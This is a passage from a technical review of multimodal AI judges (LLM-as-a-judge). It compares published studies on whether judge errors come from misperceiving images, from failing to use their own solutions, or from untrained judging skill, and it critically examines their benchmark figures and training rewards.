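| Own solution and verdict | 65.5 | 21.1 |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse. This counts against a simple version of the first view, that practice at solving should improve judging. Adding the solution reward to the verdict reward helped, which suggests that the judge has to learn to use its solution as well as produce one.

But the evidence for that mechanism is indirect. The reward adds the two half-points, so the judge earns the first even if its verdict contradicts its own solution. Sun and colleagues also gave the original model an ordinary judging prompt, so the fall from 37.3 to 21.1 per cent reflects both the new prompt and the training. And a gap of 21.1 per cent is still large for a judge trained to work out the answer before it grades.

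### How closely answering and judging go together

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined the same relationship using correlations, again with text only. Eleven judges graded answers from three weaker models, one answer at a time, on 21 tasks. For each answer, the study recorded whether the judge answered the question correctly itself ($G$), whether its verdict was right ($J$), and whether the graded answer was correct ($A$).

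Question difficulty makes a direct comparison of $G$ and $J$ misleading, as it did in Chen and colleagues' tests. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 out of 100 as a judge on the questions it could answer and 32.7 on the others. Averaged over three datasets, however, the share of answers the judges called correct exceeded the share that were correct by 11 to 22 percentage points. On easy questions, which the weaker models usually got right too, this bias raises a judge's score whether or not the judge uses its knowledge.

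Lin and colleagues controlled for this with a partial correlation, which measures how strongly $G$ and $J$ are related once the correctness of the graded answer is held fixed:

$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

Each $r$ on the right is the ordinary correlation between two of the three facts. Across eleven judges and three datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

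A judge that behaved exactly as the latent-solver model assumes, with a competence of 0.6 on four-option questions and equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, would have a partial correlation of about 0.77. On MMLU-Pro the real judges had values between 0.13 and 0.29, so they don't seem to have graded mainly by comparing each candidate with their own solution. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because the judges solved and graded in separate runs. The low values on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are weaker evidence because the best judges solved almost everything, which left little variation to correlate.

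Lin and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are largely independent. But a weak correlation can't explain why, because it would arise whether judges failed to use their knowledge or judging drew on a different skill, as the third view claims. They also provide more direct evidence by testing judges on wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that the judges themselves could answer. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60 per cent on these, whereas a judge that compared each answer with its own would have rejected nearly all of them.

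Their remedy, self-reference, forces that comparison. The judge answers the question before it sees the candidate, and its answer then replaces the usual reference answer in the judging prompt. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5.

The method makes a judge behave more like a latent solver, so a higher correlation is almost built in and doesn't by itself mean better grading. The judge's competence then limits how well the method works. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

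### Misreading the image and ignoring a correct reading

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to separate two ways a judge can accept a false description of an image. In the first, the judge misreads the image. In the second, which they call response anchoring, the judge reads the image correctly when asked about it directly but still scores the false answer at least as high as the true one.

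In one example, a question about a table of Nobel Prize winners asks how many more winners Canada had than Italy in the 1990s. The table gives 8 and 1, so the answer is 7, but the candidate response gives 7 and 3, for a difference of 4. Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge, stated the correct counts and difference in its critique. It then called the candidate response accurate and gave it 5 out of 5, where human raters had given it 1. The judge read the table and did the subtraction correctly, but failed when it compared its result with the candidate's.

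To count such cases, Park and colleagues needed wrong answers whose only errors were visual. Their method starts from an answer that matches the known correct one. A strong model such as GPT-5 lists a few visual details that the answer depends on, such as the number of objects or the colour of a cylinder. It then rewrites the answer with one or more of these details changed, keeping the same structure, format and level of detail. A filter discards any rewrite that still reaches the correct answer. In the public restroom example, the model might change "three sinks and three mirrors" to "two sinks and three mirrors" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Unlike the original pair, the resulting two answers give the judge no reason to prefer one for its length or style.

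Another version of each answer adds a reasoning mistake to the changed visual detail. The untrained judges told these answers from the correct ones more than 80 per cent of the time. When only the visual detail was wrong, their accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent. They evidently caught many of the answers with both errors by noticing the bad reasoning, which a judge can do without looking at the image.

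Park and colleagues then compared correct answers with visually edited ones on items from an existing benchmark for multimodal judges. Whenever a judge failed to score the correct answer higher, they checked whether the same judge could answer the question directly. They counted the error as anchoring if the judge could and as a misreading if it couldn't.

| Judge | Misread the image (%) | Read it correctly but misjudged (%) | All errors (%) |
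|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Perception-Judge, trained from Flex-Judge | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

Anchoring accounts for 54 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's errors and 60 per cent of Flex-Judge's. In the slides for their conference talk, Park and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a bigger problem than failing to see the image correctly. The Flex-Judge figures support this better than the Qwen2.5-VL figures, where the two kinds of error differ by only 2.4 points, with no margin of error reported.

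These percentages are shares of all pairs, so they aren't directly comparable with the solve-to-judge gap, which counts only questions that the judge can solve. But we can use the table to calculate a lower bound on that gap. Qwen2.5-VL failed the direct question on at least 14.0 per cent of the pairs, so it passed on at most 86.0 per cent and misjudged at least 16.4/86.0, or 19 per cent, of those. The same calculation gives at least 16 per cent for Flex-Judge. Both figures are compatible with the 14 to 37 per cent that Sun and colleagues found for text.

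### Training on ordered triplets

Perception-Judge, the trained judge in the last row, learned from about 3,000 sets of three answers: the correct one, one with a changed visual detail, and one with both a changed detail and bad reasoning. The judge scores all three, and its scores should rank them in that order, from best to worst. The reward equals the share of the three possible pairs that the judge ranks correctly. A fully correct order earns 1, one swap of neighbours earns 2/3, a complete reversal earns 0, and the two remaining orders earn 1/3. Park and colleagues train the judge on this reward with GRPO. They need no human ratings of the edited answers, because the way they made the answers determines the intended order.

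The reward is less specific to perception than its purpose suggests. A judge earns 2/3 if it ranks the visually wrong answer first, the correct one second and the doubly wrong one last, a mistake that would mislead a policy in training. It also earns 2/3 if it ranks the correct answer first but swaps the two wrong ones, which would usually matter much less.

After training, anchoring errors fell from 14.1 to 7.6 per cent and misreadings from 9.4 to 6.7 per cent. If anchoring comes from unused ability, it should be easier to train away than misreading, and it did fall by more. But the training and test answers were produced by the same kind of editing, so the judge may have learned what a planted error tends to look like. Park and colleagues removed overlapping items from the training data, which rules out memorised questions but not this possibility.

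The improvement was smaller in tests against human preferences. Flex-Judge agreed with human raters on 62.3 per cent of pairs, excluding ties. Park and colleagues trained three versions of it on 10,000 examples each. Training on ordinary preference pairs, with no specially edited answers, raised agreement to 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for pairs of edited answers and 64.8 per cent for ordered triplets. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the edited answers. Human raters also care about helpfulness and detail, so agreement with them is an imprecise measure of whether a judge checks the image. Still, these results give little reason to expect the large improvement on edited answers to carry over to ordinary ones.

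### Is a correct direct answer proof of seeing?

The division between misreading and anchoring depends on the direct question, which is only a proxy for what the judge perceives. A model can answer it correctly by guessing or from general knowledge. *Do You See Me* (2025) paired reasoning questions about images with questions about the visual details they depend on, and in several cases models got the reasoning question right and the perception question wrong. When this happens, Park and colleagues' method counts a misreading as anchoring. The method can also make the opposite error, because a judge that reads the image correctly may reason badly and fail the direct question.

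A direct question may also be an easier task than grading a whole answer. LLaVA-v1.5 showed the same difference when it included a nonexistent potted plant in a description but answered no when asked directly whether there was one. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), having the model check its descriptions with direct questions reduced the share that mentioned a nonexistent object from 49.0 to 36.0 per cent. So the model had some ability that it didn't use when writing freely, but we can't assume that this ability is available in every task.

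The candidate answer may even change how the judge reads the image. In that case the judge never forms a correct reading that it could then ignore when grading. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested a similar effect on newer models, though the text was a caption-like sentence and the models weren't acting as judges. They used 499 images of scenes that defy common sense, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9 per cent of the questions correctly when it received the image and the sentence together. It scored 84.2 per cent when it first described the image without seeing the sentence and a second call then weighed the description against the sentence. With the same two calls but the sentence visible from the start, it scored 63.7 per cent, so hiding the sentence during the first call raised the score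 by about 20 points.

The result is less clear-cut than the jump from 7.9 to 84.2 suggests. GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3 per cent when asked the question with the image alone, so a direct question would have missed much of what the model could extract from the image. Park and colleagues' probe might likewise underestimate what their judges can see. Hiding the sentence lowered the score of another model, Kimi-K2.5, from 64.0 to 58.8 per cent. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for a sample of 100 images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 per cent even when shown the image and sentence together.

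Two features of Park and colleagues' test affect how far their percentages apply to a judge in use. The test counts a tie as an error, although equal scores do not train the policy to prefer the false answer to the true one. More importantly, a model planted the errors in the edited answers, so the test largely leaves out the errors that a judge and policy share when their base models are similar. Including those errors would probably make the share of misreadings higher than in the table and the share of anchoring lower.

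### Looking before grading

If judges have ability that they don't use, an obvious remedy is to make them answer the question or describe the image before they grade. *MJ1* (2026) does this with a multimodal judge that writes down what it sees, splits the candidate answers into separate claims, checks each claim against its observations and then gives a score. Sun and colleagues' prompt uses a similar order. The weakness of both methods is that the candidates are already in the judge's context when it writes its own account. Lin and colleagues' self-reference avoids this because the judge answers before it sees the candidate.

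Hiding the candidate answer from the judge helps little when the judge can't answer the question itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this with medical images. Six open models answered questions from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0 per cent of the wrong ones. The models also solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. In 79.0 per cent of the cases where the earlier answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. A high figure is unsurprising, since the model had already failed these questions once, but a judge built from the same model as the policy faces such questions whenever the policy makes a mistake.

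Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. When the new answer differed from the one under review, they reduced the disagreement to a single visual question and asked the model that question without showing it either answer. A fixed rule then kept or withdrew the approval based on the model's reply. The check withdrew 23.9 per cent of the wrong approvals, but also 12.1 per cent of the right ones.

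## The view that judging can be trained as a separate skill

On the third view, judging is a skill a model has to learn, and how developers train a judge matters more than which base model they start from. Much of the evidence for this view also supports the second, because a model that solves a question but misjudges answers to it may be failing to use an ability it has, or may never have learned to judge. But the third view leads to a more definite prediction, which is that a small model trained to judge should judge better than a much larger one without that training, even if the larger one sees and solves more.

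Several trained judges have done so, but their scores are hard to interpret. Training may have improved how the model reads images, a gain in competence that would support the first view. It may also have fixed a trivial fault, such as calling every comparison a tie, or taught the model what errors in a particular test look like. Comparing each judge with the base model it was trained from, and its training data with the test, removes some of this ambiguity.

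### Critic training

In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, on 113,000 examples of grading. About 73,000 of these contain a single answer with a score and an explanation, both from GPT-4o. The other 40,000 contain two answers with a known preference from human annotators or GPT-4V, and GPT-4o wrote a reason for that preference. The model learned to predict the verdicts and explanations with the ordinary next-token loss.

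Xiong and colleagues compared the judges' choices with human preferences on two sets of answer pairs. The table gives the percentage of agreement, leaving out ties.

| Test set | 7B untrained | 7B trained | 72B untrained | 72B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision Arena | 64.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 55.0 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

Training brought the model with 7 billion parameters to about the level of an untrained model ten times its size. The larger model gained only 1.4 to 2.8 points from training. It may already have had most of the skill the smaller one learned, or there may have been little left to gain, since GPT-4o also agreed with the human annotators on only about 73 per cent of the pairs in each set.

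The smaller model improved partly because, before training, it often gave the same verdict regardless of the answer, such as "tie" on one test or a score of 6 on another. Better perception is an unlikely explanation for the gain, since Xiong and colleagues report that training largely preserved the model's performance on other visual tasks and brought modest gains in visual chat.

Li and colleagues found larger gains in VL-RewardBench. Training raised accuracy by 14.7 points for the version that scores answers singly and by 9.2 points for the one that compares pairs. Given the accuracies of the two trained versions, the untrained model must have started at 38.2 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

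The starting point is low partly because Li and colleagues filtered about three-quarters of the test to select for the mistakes of four small models, one of which was a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. On the hallucination pairs, in which the worse answer typically describes something that isn't in the image, the untrained model was right only 20.1 per cent of the time. Any training that disrupted its usual pattern of answers would have moved that figure towards 50, even if it taught the model nothing about images. On the reasoning pairs, which did not go through this filter, the untrained model scored 57.1 per cent, and Wang and colleagues list the trained one as barely higher, at 59.1.

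The training and test data also share sources. Xiong and colleagues took training pairs from two collections, VLFeedback and RLHF-V, and Li and colleagues took test pairs from both. Xiong and colleagues state that their training data do not overlap with any evaluation benchmark, but VL-RewardBench appeared after LLaVA-Critic, so their statement cannot cover it.

### Reasoning learned from text

Text-only examples of careful grading are much easier to generate than labelled comparisons of answers about images. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX-Judge*, trained a multimodal judge on such text alone. They had JudgeLRM-7B, a text-only judge that reasons before it scores, evaluate a large number of text answers. They selected about 1,000 of these evaluations whose scores matched GPT-4o's, favouring those with longer reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. Without further training,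 the resulting judge graded answers about images in VL-RewardBench with 48.6 per cent accuracy, up from 36.3 per cent before fine-tuning. The same method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also accepts audio, from 23.5 to 48.0 per cent.

No image passed through the encoder during this training, so the encoder could not have improved. The training changed how the language model reached a verdict, so text can apparently teach a procedure for judging. When Ko and colleagues trained the model to give its verdict before its reasons instead of after them, it scored only 39.3 per cent. Adding more text examples improved the model's judging of text but made its judging of images worse. Ko and colleagues attribute this decline to forgetting, in which the language model loses some of its ability to use visual features.

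They also trained a version on 1,000 examples with images, and it scored 43.8 per cent. This doesn't show that training on text works better, because they did not check the image examples against GPT-4o's scores and those examples were probably of lower quality.

Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, combined reasoning from text with practice on images. They obtained labelled comparisons cheaply by taking existing questions with good answers and having a multimodal model write worse versions of the answers, with planted errors such as an invented object, a missing detail, a wrong calculation or a false fact. The judge sees two to four candidates and must pick the original answer.

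Pi and colleagues obtained the reasoning in three steps:

1. A multimodal model describes the image in words.
2. A text-only reasoning model receives the description, the question and the candidates, along with a hint about which one is correct, and writes an argument for choosing it.
3. Another language model deletes any mention of the hint and changes phrases such as "the image description" to "the image".

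The judge first learns to imitate these arguments, then learns through GRPO to choose the best candidate. The reward is 0.9 for the right choice and 0.1 for the right format, but zero for a response over a length limit. Pi and colleagues added the limit because the judge had begun to repeat itself or reason without stopping.

The model that wrote the arguments was given a description instead of the image, along with the correct choice. When the description left out the decisive detail, the model still had to justify that choice. Imitating such arguments can teach a judge to compare answers methodically, but it could also teach it to report visual details without evidence. The training with real images may correct this, since an invented detail will often lead to the wrong choice.

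MR. Judge and Flex-Judge have the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Of the two papers, only the Flex-Judge paper, by Ko and colleagues, reports how that model performed before training. The table shows percentage accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 37.7 | 33.1 | 48.2 | 36.3 |
| Flex-Judge | 46.1 | 43.4 | 62.9 | 48.6 |
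| MR. Judge | 68.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 75.5 |

The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different prompts and the test changed slightly after Ko and colleagues had finished. On reasoning pairs, training on a thousand text examples did as much for Flex-Judge as the whole training programme did for MR. Judge. On hallucination pairs, however, MR. Judge is 40 points ahead, and Flex-Judge still scores below chance.

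The reasoning that MR. Judge learned by imitation explains little of that lead. When Pi and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and used only reinforcement learning on images, the judge still scored 82.5 per cent on hallucination pairs and 72.7 per cent overall. Most of its advantage therefore came from practice at telling good answers from copies with planted errors. Part of the test was built the same way, since POVID, one of the collections behind the hallucination pairs, consists of accurate image descriptions and copies with added errors. Like the judge that Park and colleagues trained on edited answers, MR. Judge may partly have learned what a planted error looks like.

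MR. Judge did learn something that applies to natural errors. Pi and colleagues had it choose among four answers that other models wrote to questions from MM-Vet, a test with free-form answers. Total scores were 3.8 to 7.7 points higher than with those models' ordinary answers. Even Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MR. Judge's own base model, rose from 64.0 to 67.8. Pi and colleagues did not try an untrained judge, so it is unknown how much one would have added.

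### Reading a verdict from a frozen model

If a base model already registers the errors that a trained judge catches, a developer should be able to extract that information without changing the model. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did so with Qwen3-VL. They froze the whole model and trained only a linear head, a list of weights that turns the model's internal state into one number. For an image and question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the score is

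$$s(x,y) = w^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector that an intermediate layer computes for token $t$ and $w$ holds the weights. In the 2-billion-parameter model, $w$ has 2,048 entries. The result is a scalar reward model.

Li, Fan and colleagues trained the head to score captions higher than altered copies of them. For example, a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence was altered to make the fence blue. The training used no human preference labels, although they used a labelled test to choose which layer to read.

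On VL-RewardBench, the head on the 8-billion-parameter model was right 68.2 per cent of the time. The same model scored 54.2 per cent when its verdict was the answer to which it assigned the higher probability as text. Since nothing in the model had changed, it must already have contained the information behind the extra 14 points. That information was easier to extract from the middle of the network, with the best results coming from a layer twelve below the top.

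This is good evidence that training can improve a judge without improving its perception, but it doesn't show that a linear head is a good substitute for a written judgement. Text probability is a weak baseline. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.6 per cent when it wrote out a verdict and 59.9 per cent when it used its head. On VL-RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model's head improved mainly on the hallucination pairs, which resemble its training data, and did slightly worse than the untrained model on the general pairs.

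Another of their experiments supports the third view more directly. They trained two heads on the 2-billion-parameter model, using different subsets of the same altered captions. One subset contained the alterations that were easiest to detect with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and the other contained the hardest. The two heads scored almost the same on one general test of reward models. On VL-RewardBench, however, one head got 72.0 per cent of hallucination pairs and 63.4 per cent of reasoning pairs right, while the other got 78.4 and 56.8 per cent. Both heads used the same base model, so the difference in what they were good at came from the choice of training comparisons.

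A high test score may therefore mean only that the training comparisons resembled the test. When Li, Fan and colleagues retrained the head on a policy's own correct and incorrect outputs, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped to 61.5 per cent, but the head became better at picking captions without invented objects.

### From text through captions to images

Wang and colleagues' MSRL uses much more text than Flex-Judge and then moves towards images in stages. Its base model is InternVL3.5, in sizes from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

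In the text stage, Wang and colleagues first train the model to imitate 40,000 text-only preference examples with written reasons, so that it learns the format. They then train it on 400,000 text comparisons with GRPO. They freeze the vision encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model, so this stage cannot alter either one.

Wang and colleagues next train the judge on about 20,000 comparisons that originally involved images or videos, replacing each image or video with a caption written by GPT-5. The judge also earns 0.2 points for correctly naming the kind of task. They mix in some of the earlier text examples to prevent forgetting. They then transfer the skill to real images by a form of distillation, training the judge to reproduce selected outputs of an earlier version of itself. The earlier version sees both the image and the caption and writes several critiques. Wang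 and colleagues discard the critiques that disagree with the majority verdict and keep the most confident of the rest. They then train the judge to produce the caption and that critique from the image alone.

The last stage trains the judge on about 20,000 comparisons that include the original images and videos. The judge writes a caption before it evaluates the answers.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average across the three parts of VL-RewardBench from 52.7 to 75.9 per cent, but its score on Multimodal RewardBench rose only from 75.8 to 80.5 per cent. This difference suggests that much of the gain on VL-RewardBench came from correcting faults that the test happens to expose. For example, the untrained model got only 36.8 per cent of the reasoning pairs right, which is worse than random guessing, so it was probably making some systematic mistake or failing to give usable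 verdicts.

A fairer baseline is a judge that Wang and colleagues trained on the same image and video comparisons as MSRL, but without the earlier stages. It scored 66.6 per cent on VL-RewardBench, 9.3 points below MSRL. Any overlap between those comparisons and the test should have helped both judges, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

Removing the text stage from MSRL lowered its score by about 7 points, to 68.8 per cent. That stage could not have improved the encoder, so its benefit must come from better use of the encoder's output, although part of it may come from the format training that Wang and colleagues removed at the same time. Removing the last stage lowered the score by 3.3 points. Some of that stage's benefit could come from better perception, because the encoder could change by then, but it could also come from ordinary practice at judging.

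Wang and colleagues also replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's captions and tested the judge as it stood after the caption stage. With the best mixture of training data, it was right 75.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the finished judge with the images themselves. If perception were the main obstacle, captions from GPT-5, a far stronger model, might have helped more. But a general caption can omit the detail that an answer depends on, which would also keep the score down.

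### What larger models gain

According to Wang and colleagues, MSRL helped at every model size from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models benefited more from the text stage. This supports both the third view and the first. A method that works at every size adds something that size alone doesn't provide, but if larger models gain more from it, the skill also depends on the model's underlying ability.

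Their detailed results for two of the sizes show a simpler pattern. These are average accuracies on VL-RewardBench, in per cent.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Image and video comparisons only | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| Full MSRL | 69.7 | 75.9 |

The full method added 9.2 points to the smaller model's score and 9.3 to the larger model's. Doubling the size added less, about 6 points with either kind of training, and a developer could combine both gains. The claim that larger models benefit more from the method depends on the results at the other sizes.

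### Describing the image first

*MJ1*, from March 2026, makes the strongest case that the training method matters more than scale. Its developers work at Haize Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in good judges. Their argument starts with attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. For every token it writes, the model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. As a critique gets longer, the image tokens share that total with more text. The developers argue that by the time a judge writes its scores, it gives the image little weight.

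They take this claim from earlier research and do not measure attention in their own judge. Some of the research they cite concerns a decline in attention with depth in the network, not with the length of the text. One method, FastV, removes half of the visual tokens after the second layer of the language model with almost no loss of performance, because deeper layers give these tokens little weight. This suggests that the early layers may already have copied the useful visual information into other tokens, so low attention to the image at the end of a critique doesn't prove that the judge has lost the information.

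MJ1's remedy is to make the judge write down what it sees at the start, when little text competes with the image. It then has to work through five stages in a fixed order:

$$\text{observations} \rightarrow \text{claims} \rightarrow \text{verification} \rightarrow \text{evaluation} \rightarrow \text{scores}$$

For the public restroom, the judge might record three sinks and three mirrors in its observations. It would then list each answer's claims, such as "two sinks", "four mirrors" and "sensor taps". In the verification stage, it checks every claim against the observations, so it should reject the first two claims. It then evaluates both answers against a list of criteria and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties. If the judge wrongly records two sinks in its observations, it can carry out every later stage perfectly and still favour the wrong answer.

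The developers tried this prompt on the untrained base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, with 500 comparisons from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test that covers both generated images and reasoning about images. Accuracy rose from 62.4 to 66.2 per cent on image editing and from 53.4 to 55.1 per cent on reasoning, compared with a prompt that left the reasoning open. These gains must come from better use of the model, because nothing in it had changed. But both are small, and the second, eight or nine more correct verdicts out of 500, could easily be chance. The gains also don't confirm the attention explanation, since a judge might do better with any prompt that makes it check the answers claim by claim.

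### Rewarding a judge for consistency

The training begins with imitation of example critiques and continues with GRPO. The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{cons}}$$

The judge earns up to 0.2 points for following the format, 1 point for preferring the right answer, and 1 point for consistency. To test consistency, the developers swap the two answers in the prompt and swap the labels A and B throughout the judge's observations, claims and verification. They then delete its evaluation and scores and have it write them again. The judge earns the point only if it prefers the same answer as before, rather than whichever answer comes first.

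Before the developers added this test to the reward, the judge chose answer A about twice as often as answer B, although each was correct equally often. The new reward nearly removed the imbalance.

It is much less certain that this training also makes the judge look at the image. In the swap test, the judge reuses its earlier observations with the labels exchanged, so it can pass by following them whether or not they match the image. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would also pass, because swapping the labels doesn't change which answer is longer. The developers concede that a judge could earn the reward by writing coherent text that has nothing to do with the image, which they call "consistency theater". They consider this difficult, because the judge has to commit to observations before it evaluates anything, but they don't rule it out.

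Only the reward for correctness can penalise such a judge, and it has no more weight than the reward for consistency. In a well-formatted critique, a wrong verdict that stays the same after the swap earns 1.2 points, as does a right verdict that changes. The developers reduce this problem by skipping comparisons that the judge gets wrong in all 32 attempts.

### Shuffled and blank images

To support the link between consistency and vision, the developers gave the untrained model the five-stage prompt with the correct images, images from other comparisons, or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell to near chance with both the wrong images and the blank square, so the model could not have judged these comparisons from text alone. Its verdicts were most consistent when it was given the correct images, less consistent when it was given the blank square, and least consistent when it was given the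 wrong images.

The developers explain the order by the observations the model writes. With a wrong image, the model accurately describes a scene that contradicts both answers. With no image, it makes up observations, which may happen to agree with the answers. The developers conclude that consistency measures how well the reasoning fits the image.

The blank-image result also supports the opposite conclusion. A model that could see nothing was more consistent than one that correctly described its image. Made-up observations can therefore help a judge pass the swap test, a failure the developers concede is possible. More importantly, the developers ran these trials before training. Consistency may accompany attention to the image in a model that hasn't been rewarded for consistency, but stop doing so once training rewards it. Repeating the trials on the trained judge would show whether this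 happened.

### Where MJ1's gains come from

MJ1 scored 77.0 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5 per cent for its untrained base. The table breaks these results down by part of the test and gives the number of training examples of the same kind as each part.

| Part of the test | Untrained (%) | MJ1 (%) | Gain (points) | Similar training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 60.0 | 80.2 | 20.2 | 12,000 |
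| Image editing | 59.5 | 78.1 | 18.6 | 38,000 |
| Mixed text and images | 57.3 | 73.5 | 16.2 | None |
| Reasoning | 57.3 | 76.4 | 19.1 | 20,000 |

The developers chose training data to match the test's categories, so some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the tasks. But MJ1 also improved by 16.2 points, only slightly less than on the other parts, on replies that mix text and images, a category with no training data of its own. This is the best sign that MJ1 learned something general about judging. Familiarity could still have helped indirectly, since judging mixed replies involves judging generated images.

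Using a larger model from the same family without this training helped much less. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters as MJ1's base, scored 62.9 per cent, 4.4 points above that base. Training raised the base's score by 18.5 points. For a developer choosing between these two improvements, the third view is right.

The comparison with the strongest commercial model is less favourable to this view. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model used with prompting alone, scored 76.3 per cent. MJ1's lead of 0.7 points could be due to chance in a test of 4,000 comparisons, and Gemini was ahead on reasoning and on mixed replies. A sufficiently capable base model can evidently match MJ1 without its training, as the first view predicts.

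The developers stress that MJ1 has only 3 billion active parameters. Its base is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its network into separate blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. The model stores 30 billion parameters and can draw on different ones for different tokens, so the 3 billion figure is a better measure of the computation each token requires than of the model's capacity. The developers also say that MJ1 beats models orders of magnitude larger, but they give no parameter count for Gemini.

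None of these results separates better perception from better use of what is perceived. The developers did not test MJ1 on plain questions about images before and after training, or report the accuracy of a judge trained on the same data without the five stages or the swap test. The prompt alone produced gains of 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on reasoning, while the full training produced gains of 18.6 and 19.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on 70,000 labelled comparisons, which could have taught MJ1 to perceive more, to use what it perceives, or to recognise what human annotators tend to prefer.

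## Whether seeing or reasoning is the weaker part

A developer trying to improve a judge has to decide whether to work on its perception or its reasoning. In 2024 Li and colleagues concluded from VL-RewardBench that perception was the main bottleneck. They reported error rates above 67 per cent on comparisons that depend on whether an object is present or what it is, and an average of 41.8 per cent on comparisons that require reasoning. However, they selected the two kinds of comparison in different ways, so the error rates don't show which ability is weaker. Later tests have given conflicting results.

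### The two parts of VL-RewardBench

VL-RewardBench contains 1,250 pairs of answers, each labeled with the better one. Of these, 932 come from five existing collections of preference data. Some of these pairs answer everyday requests about images, and in others the worse answer describes something the image doesn't show. To select them, Li and colleagues had four small models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and Qwen2-VL-7B) judge every candidate pair three times with the order shuffled. They kept only the 3,785 pairs that every model misjudged in most of its three attempts. Human annotators then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, poor images, or questions that needed expert knowledge.

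The annotators also tagged the kind of error in the worse answer. Of the 895 tags, 531 were for errors about whether an object exists, 184 for errors in recognising things such as text, positions and faces, 69 for errors about an attribute such as colour, and 60 for errors in counting.

The other 318 pairs are answers to questions from MMMU-Pro and from MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, and Li and colleagues paired answers of nearly equal length. GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them. No model filtered these pairs for difficulty.

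The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 16 models tested. The macro average is the mean of the three categories, so it gives the 318 reasoning pairs as much weight as the 749 hallucination pairs.

| Judge | Hallucination | General | Reasoning | Macro average | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.1 | 31.6 | 51.1 | 33.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 32.8 | 38.1 | 58.0 | 43.0 | 39.5 |
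| Molmo-7B | 31.8 | 31.1 | 56.2 | 39.7 | 37.5 |
| Molmo-72B | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.9 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.4 | 33.3 | 56.6 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 57.3 | 42.6 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5 | 41.7 | 58.2 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 49.1 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | 50.8 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 67.2 |

The large gap between perception and reasoning comes from the weaker judges. GPT-4o was wrong about almost equally often on the hallucination pairs (32.4 per cent) and the reasoning pairs (29.5 per cent). Gemini 1.5 Pro made more mistakes on reasoning pairs than on hallucination pairs.

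### How the errors changed with model size

Li and colleagues also found that increasing model size improved perception more than reasoning. Qwen2-VL's 7-billion-parameter version made counting errors on 74.1 per cent of the relevant pairs, compared with 55.9 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter version. Reasoning errors fell by only 6.0 points on average, and Li and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may require changes to how the models are built.

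That average matches the mean of three very different results in the table. The reasoning error rate was 12.3 points lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini and 6.9 points lower for the larger Qwen2-VL than for the smaller one, but 1.3 points higher for the larger Molmo. But on hallucination pairs, the larger model in each of these families was at least 10 points more accurate.

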